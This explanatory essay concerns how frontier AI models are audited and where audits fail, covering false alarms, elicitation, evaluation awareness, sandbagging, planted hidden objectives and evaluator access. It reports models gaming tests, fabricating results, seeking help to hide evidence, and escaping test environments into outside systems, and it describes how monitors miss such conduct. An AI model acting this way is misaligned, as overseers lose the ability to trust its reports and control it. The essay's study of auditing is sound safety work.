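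None of these studies measured human auditors, but people who read the same documents and start from the same assumptions probably tend to miss the same things, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied heavily on material from Anthropic. A second reviewer's difference from the first therefore matters as well as their skill. If the first reviewer misses 20% of problems, adding one who misses half of them, but independently, brings the joint miss rate down to 10%. Adding a much more skilled reviewer whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.5 brings it down only to 12%.

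### False alarms

Searching real use for rare harm is difficult for a different reason: false flags can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one session in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 100 million sessions, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in 10,000 is correct. If those sessions are one day's traffic and a person needs five minutes to check each flag, the developer needs more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

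To reduce false alarms, a developer can make the monitor less sensitive, which lets more harmful sessions through, or pass the flagged sessions to a second monitor. If the second monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about one in 100 sessions flagged by both is actually harmful. But both monitors may well flag the same harmless sessions, such as a novelist's questions about poisons.

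False alarm rates can be higher than 1%. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations into real ones and tests. It classified nearly all the tests correctly, but it also labelled 5.38% of 300,000 real conversations as tests, about 16,000 false alarms. Some of these came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common a rare failure is. If a grader wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, a model that never fails would appear to fail ten times per 100,000 answers, several times the 1.7 per 100,000 that OpenAI forecast for calculator hacking. If the judge that Angell and colleagues used had the same error rate, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of the requests after 10,000 tries at each. False alarms probably do not explain most of the 74% they found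 for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same judge gave a figure of only 18% for another model, Olmo-3-7B. The possibility of false alarms is still a reason to have people read a sample of the flagged answers.

### The most a model can do

A model that solves a hacking exercise has shown it can do so, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given poor tools or too little time by the testers. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. The rule of three doesn't help when elicitation is poor, because 10,000 failed attempts with bad tools only put an upper bound on how often the model succeeds with bad tools. A model may also underperform deliberately, but its measured performance can fall far short of its ability even when it doesn't.

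Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model can read and write while working on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied the effect of raising this limit in experiments with the security company Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so a criminal could easily afford many.

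A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expressed the difference in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. One simulated attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones did, so a developer that keeps its old limit may increasingly underestimate its new models.

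Extra tokens help much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, the token budgets were far larger than evaluators normally use. The extra budget added about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks, the gain was about 0.3 points.

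Feedback explains part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget added 15.5 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not. A hacker gets this kind of feedback from the target, because an attack either works or fails. Someone trying to make a biological weapon gets it much more slowly, from laboratory work. The models could also submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any was correct. This scoring is suitable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it overstates how useful the model is to someone who cannot tell which answer is right.

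An auditor should ask for a curve showing how scores change with the test budget, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even these expensive tests did not reach the models' limits. Better tools or further training might also raise the scores, but evaluators often cannot train the model further, as METR could not with GPT-4.

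According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This seems the right way to treat an inconclusive result, though the argument for release then depends on how well the safeguards work.

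### Hazards nobody has thought of

Testing a sample of a model's responses can put an upper limit on how often a known failure occurs, provided that the sample resembles real use and the grader recognises the failure. It puts no limit on a hazard that nobody is looking for. Before releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could have run a million tests of whether the model would help with weapons, and passed them all, without learning that the update made the model more sycophantic.

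Reviewers can partly fix this by reading a sample of conversations for any new kind of misbehaviour, or having a model do so. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search of this kind on their simulated conversations and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. They consider this limited evidence, because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common. Their threshold for detecting a new behaviour was a rate of about 0.003%, based on applying the rule of three to 100,000 conversations. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

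Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, told Krywko that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". OpenAI's method partly addresses this by running old conversations through an unreleased model, but it can only find problems that those conversations bring out. Williams and colleagues concede that it would miss rare dangers that come from new abilities or tools. Ordinary chats would hardly have revealed that OpenAI's long-running model would break out of its restricted environment to post on GitHub.

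For hazards of this kind, an auditor has to rely on evidence other than failure rates. One option is to examine which networks and passwords the model can access, how much it can spend, and whether someone could stop it in time if it misbehaved. Limits on access, if they work, protect against misbehaviour that nobody predicted, so an auditor must test them.

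## When the model behaves differently under test

An AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and act differently from how it would with a real user, so an auditor may measure behaviour that occurs only in audits. By contrast, a company's accounts may have been falsified, but they do not change when an auditor reads them.

People tend to run together three problems that distort results in different ways:

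- Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It does no damage unless the model acts on it. If it does, the result may look too good, because the model behaves well for the test, or too bad, because the model concludes that the scenario is fake and its actions cannot hurt anyone.
- Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. It makes a dangerous ability look smaller than it is.
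- Cheating on the scoring means earning marks by some route other than doing the task, such as finding the answer. If the testers miss it, the model looks more able than it is. If they catch it, they still don't know whether the model could have done the task honestly.

A model can do any one of these without the others. For example, it may exploit a faulty grader without considering whether the task is a test, or recognise a test and still make an honest effort to do its best.

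### How well models recognise a test

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that someone might have inserted a piece of text to see if it was paying attention. A year later, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can recognize tests. Needham's team showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic work.

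Li and colleagues, who included two researchers at AISI, repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The transcripts and questions had changed, so the scores do not measure how much models improved after 2025.

The ratings may also partly reflect writing style. In a side experiment with six models, all six rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model appeared in the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly. Even if it does, the method shows only that the model can recognize a test when asked, and the model may never do so unprompted.

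Evaluators therefore also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an external evaluator, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. The company explained that the model had said it was in a test so often that the results could not be trusted to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

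Filtering the training data may not stop a model from becoming aware that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which this awareness rose even though researchers had removed the examples that showed it.

By 2026 Anthropic was also looking for awareness of being tested that models did not put into words. It used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into plain-language descriptions, and an AI investigator compared these with what the model wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test in which the model talked over many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting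 a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, but the descriptions of the model's internal state included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the latest figures, which come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, a judge model flagged 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts as cases where internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The judge relied on another tool's descriptions and could easily be wrong in individual cases, but the comparison between models is still worrying.

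### What recognition does to behaviour

A choice influenced by the model's awareness of being tested could be trivial. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour or in which direction, and without this information readers cannot correct the audit's results for the effect.

Anthropic had tried to measure the effect in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful operator instructions. Ordinary tests could therefore make the model look a little safer than it is. Anthropic's alternative explanation was that the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, and would do the same with real users. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic again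 reported only modest effects on behaviour.

A small outside experiment in November 2026 found a much larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An auditor whose test was equally recognisable would have seen about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial environment, but it suggests that findings of modest effects in earlier models may not hold for newer ones.

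People who check a grader's work can also make mistakes. When peralice's group separately ran Fable 5.2 on a benchmark the group was developing, the automated graders flagged some runs as cheating. At first, peralice took these flags for false alarms because the model's account of its work seemed honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had described solutions materially different from those in its code.

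A model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse. Anthropic's investigator found cases in which Mythos 5.1 apparently took its environment to be fake and then did something it had no permission to do. These cases matter even if the tests were unrealistic, because a model can mistake a real environment for a fake one, and Claude models had already got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic has since added a measure of how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation is not real.

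### When a test yields no usable number

A model may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which is called sandbagging. To look for it, Anthropic had a grader model read 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 taking tests of dangerous capabilities, 500 in biology and chemistry and 300 in cybersecurity. The grader gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Even if the grader were perfect, the rule of three means that the true rate could still be nearly 0.4% at 95% confidence. No grader that only reads transcripts is close to perfect, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one.

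Cheating is easier to see but can distort a measurement just as much, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR more to work with than most outside testers get: the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's key safety claims.

METR set out to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The set of software tasks, which METR (2026) had enlarged in January, contains 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or longer. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

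The result then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the usual rule would have put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Seven months earlier, it had been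 able to give GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right, but an argument from the trend would fail for a model that jumped well ahead of it, and that is the kind of model evaluators most need to catch.

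Cheating does not always affect results this much. Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, but marking them wrong lowered the score only from 83.97% to 83.73%. Sol's cheating had a larger effect because METR had so few long tasks.

OpenAI disclosed "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, quoted by R&D World, and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR found this fairly reassuring, since a company that notices and reports overt misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the reported incidents, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

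This reasoning is sound, but it means that a cleaner record could mean either that the model has improved or that its problems are better hidden. An evaluator cannot tell which from test results alone, and would also have to know how the developer trained the model, particularly whether training had penalised visible signs of bad intent.

### Searching for planted problems

In an auditing game, researchers plant a problem in a model, and teams that do not know what it is try to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can measure how often an auditing method misses it.

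In a study Anthropic published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective connected with exploiting flaws in its reward during training, then trained it to conceal this. Three of four auditing teams found the objective. The team that failed had only black-box access, so it could send the model inputs and read its outputs but nothing more. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts this team with one that had the weights and training data and succeeded. But one team's failure is weak evidence, and because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

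AISI's auditing game later that year tested whether auditors could identify models that were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was again not enough to identify them.

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times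 with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses.

With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

Tools that read or altered the target's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone. This seems to conflict with the 2025 games. The most likely explanation is that the auditor was a small AI model that had to make sense of long, noisy readouts, and it often failed to use good evidence even when it was in plain language. In one case, summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic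 during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the auditor reported sycophancy.

Some tools misled the agent. With one that altered the targets' activations to make them more honest, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the targets reported faults they did not have.

### From planted problems to real ones

Planted problems may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a short burst of extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a problem that emerges over the whole of training may be spread more widely. The auditor also knows that there is something to find. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none.

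However, some real problems are barely hidden. People who read the right transcripts could plainly see GPT-4o's flattery and Sol's cheating, whereas the models with planted problems had extra training to deny them.

Success does not carry over well even from one planted problem to another. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Goyal and colleagues similarly found that access to a model's internals helped lie detectors with the kinds of lie they had seen in training, but more access did not always help with new kinds. Nobody knows which planted model a future frontier model will most resemble, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate of a real audit's detection rate.

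The difference affects how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58% of such problems, a clean audit lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If the auditor finds 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

Developers already use automated auditors on their own models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations from about 2,100 written instructions, and most investigations contained many conversations. The range of scenarios in such an audit matters more than its size. AuditBench included Petri, an open-source Anthropic tool that turns written instructions into long test conversations. When the auditing agent had Petri's results from the standard instructions, which lean towards high-stakes sabotage, it succeeded in only 30.9% of runs, slightly fewer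 than with chat alone. It spotted models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it spotted an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60, because it spent its time following up Petri's leads. An auditor who used both methods separately would have found more than with either alone.

### What helps, and how far

Reading the chain of thought is the easiest remedy and catches a good deal of cheating, but it misses whatever the model does not write down. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The model mentioned a possible test in 1.1% of its turns in the behavioural audit, and in another 6.5% only its internal activations suggested it suspected one. Leaving aside the 9.4% of turns that were ambiguous, someone who read only the text would have caught about one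 clear case in seven.

Training can make the written reasoning even less informative. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the code that assigned rewards during reinforcement learning accidentally had access to the chain of thought in roughly 8% of cases, and Anthropic was unsure how much this mattered. Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

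Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activations represent, can reveal some of what the model's text leaves out. But it missed most of the cases in which Mythos Preview openly mentioned a test (0.8 of the 1.1%), so it cannot replace reading the text. The descriptions of Mythos 5.1's internal states come from an early version of the model, mostly from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they show what can happen but not how often. Suppressing test awareness does not solve the problem either. In Opus 4.6, it made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on unstated awareness.

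Testers can address the cause by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI does this by replaying real conversations using an unreleased model, but those conversations still contain the earlier model's messages. Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine of the most recent messages and found that the original model still influenced how much the transcript seemed like a test. Realism matters most in tests of whether an AI agent would cause a catastrophe, but it is also hardest to achieve there because testers have no recordings of real situations in which an agent had the chance.

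To check for sandbagging, a tester can train the model further on the task, rewarding correct answers. If the model was holding back, its score should jump. But the score may also jump because the training taught the model something new. This ambiguity is often acceptable for a safety decision, because the higher score is the more cautious estimate of what the model could do if misused, but it makes the method much less useful for finding out whether the model was sandbagging. The method also requires correct answers to train on, which are scarce for the hardest tasks, and it cannot show how the model would choose to behave.

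A tester with only black-box access can still measure the effect of awareness directly by running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, as peralice did. Developers could easily publish this difference next to their safety results. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be harder to interpret because the model may already treat the task as a test without the sign.

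## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Evaluators can learn a lot by questioning a model, but its answers can't confirm many of the developer's safety claims, such as those about what the company rewarded during training or how it monitors its AI agents at work. To check those claims, evaluators need the developer's permission to see more. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper written mostly at GovAI, most outside evaluators have so far had only online access to a version of the model.

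### What each kind of access can support

Anyone can test the public product. A single dangerous answer shows that the product can give one. A safe answer is harder to interpret, because it may come from the model or from a filter around it, and the company can change either at any time. These tests also don't cover models that the company uses only internally. Even so, Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public products and public information.

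With black-box access to an unreleased model, an evaluator can find problems before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups tested early versions of GPT-5 for skill at hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving overseers. Such tests can show that a model has an ability, or that a failure is rare on the kinds of request tested, but not that the company will release the same version. When a model refuses a task, the evaluator does not learn whether the model could have done it.

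To test whether a model has a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards. OpenAI let groups working on biology and cybersecurity test models with and without safeguards, and biologists tested their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. If this version fails despite good elicitation, the evaluator has some evidence that the model lacks the ability, whereas a refusal provides none. OpenAI also let several groups read the raw chain of thought, which it says allowed them to identify sandbagging or scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) that the answers alone might not have revealed. A chain of thought that shows no sign of either is weaker evidence, especially if the evaluator does not know how the company trained the model.

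White-box access adds the weights and internal activations, and often the chance to train the model further. Evaluators need this access to judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Few outsiders have the equipment to do this training themselves. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its own staff trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Outside groups spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results instead of repeating the work, and their feedback changed the final procedure. This was a sensible use of their time, but their conclusions depended on OpenAI having run and reported the experiments correctly.

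Even the finished weights do not reveal everything that happened in training. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bad tendency can grow during training and then leave no visible trace in the released model. They also report that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% at one point in its training to over 20% later on. To check a claim that training did not reward deception, an evaluator has to see versions of the model saved during training, the training tasks, and their grading rules. These records still cannot show how the model will behave in situations unlike its training.

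Documents and interviews are well suited to checking claims about the company itself. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Evaluators can use such evidence to establish what the rules are and whether staff know them, and employees can often describe weaknesses that nobody has written down. But employees, and the documents they write, may be wrong about how a safeguard works.

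An evaluator who works on site with the live systems can test the safeguards directly. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR described one of the flaws the employee found as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. If Anthropic had built a copy of the system for remote testing, METR would have had trouble confirming that the copy matched the original. Because the test covered only part of the monitoring, it could not show that the rest worked.

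More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who works in the company's offices but cannot test the model with its safeguards removed still cannot tell whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need some way to tell how much the auditor saw and how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

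- **AAL-1:** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system.
- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and can say more about risks from the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
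- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

The evidence for an audit can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records, and staff interviews. How much of this an auditor needs depends on the audit's scope and level of assurance.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They wanted every frontier developer to start there and the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

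AAL-4 is very hard to achieve because auditors can no longer assume that the company has not seriously misled them. Every favourable conclusion at the lower levels depends on that assumption, even if it is unstated. METR openly relied on it in its reviews of Anthropic. To do without it, an auditor would have to know, for example, that the company was not running another model on computers it never mentioned, which no amount of testing the disclosed models could establish.

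### Measuring what access buys

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. The same year, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued that auditors need at least black-box access. The two positions are compatible, but neither helps a regulator judge how much extra access is worth, or whether an auditor could make do with more data instead. Cen took up these questions with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho in November 2026.

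Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many of the model's responses it received, and how many parameters the probe itself had, as a proxy for computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's output. The next level added the raw scores or probabilities behind the output, and further levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

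The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and the probe had to estimate the gap using 4 to 100 queries.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the model's decision but looked equally confident. The probe had to identify which answers from 1,500 other small classifiers were false.

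The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple statements were true or false, and were sometimes instructed to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Falls by 0.04 to 0.10, given a fairly large probe | Falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
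| False answers (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Rises by about 0.19 in total | Rises up to about 100 queries per model | Little change beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies (same scale) | Rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less with each further one | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Rises by 0.035 at most |

A fairness gap is a fact about a model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough outputs can estimate it well. But a false answer looks just like a real one from outside, so probes given only the model's decision did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Access to the hidden layer nearest the input helped noticeably, probably because that layer still carried traces of what the developer had really fed into the model. Even with access to every layer, the average score was only about 0.69, so a developer who cheated this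 way would often have escaped detection.

In lie detection, access to just one hidden layer helped more than extra data. Probes with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 of probes with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. If this held for frontier models, a developer could let an auditor see a single layer near the output and keep the rest of the model secret. But Mistral, one of the four models, did not fit the pattern, because access to deeper layers continued to help and extra data could make up for having no hidden layers.

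The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. They did little better than chance on one type, in which a model changes its usual answer because the question seems harmful, and that type is uncomfortably similar to sandbagging on a test of dangerous knowledge. Training on more transcripts of the original kind of lie made most probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse at detecting the new kinds, probably because they had learned peculiarities of the original lies.

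These numbers can't be applied to the audit of a company. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and fewer than a thousand parameters each. The largest fairness probes were more than 200 times the size of the models they audited, while a real auditor's tools are usually far smaller than a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answers and could train their probes on them, but nobody has a large labeled collection of a frontier model's real lies. Their charts of the trade-offs between resources show the best of the 64 runs, picked using the test set itself, which overstates the auditor's performance. A cleverer method might do better with the same access, though.

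The experiments also did not vary access to weights, training data, documents or staff, so they can't settle whether an evaluator should be able to read a company's internal messages. The explanations for the results generalize better than the numbers. Whatever the size of the model, more outputs help an auditor check a claim about outputs, but when two different histories would produce the same output, the auditor has to examine evidence other than the output. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

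### Four companies, one assessment

METR built its *Frontier Risk Report* around companies instead of models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, whether or not any of them was about to release something. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose in the public report.

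METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing the models alone, because an agent's opportunity depends on its permissions and on who is watching it.

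A serious weakness of the design was that any company could leave the exercise, without METR telling anyone, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out, perhaps because it disliked what METR was finding. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Evaluators inside the company

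An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Apollo Research argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026). That July, OpenAI models being tested internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

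Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The team has six members, who work with company equipment and workspace supplied by Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to an ongoing arrangement. SecureBio, which tests biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic.

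OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It divides the work among four organisations, whose terms come from their own announcements and from the passages that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them.
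- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase covers no others. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another test of the company's monitors.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs. The agreement bars it from publishing results about the internal models.
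- Goodfire will study the internals of models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it does seem closer to technical help than to an audit.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the November terms fall well short of that. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive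 conversation. This may well deter employees from telling Apollo about problems that managers have ignored.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The four organisations will still see far more than the groups that tested GPT-5 did. But each will see a separate part, so all four could miss a problem that lies between the parts, such as a monitor that nobody connected to a new kind of training run.

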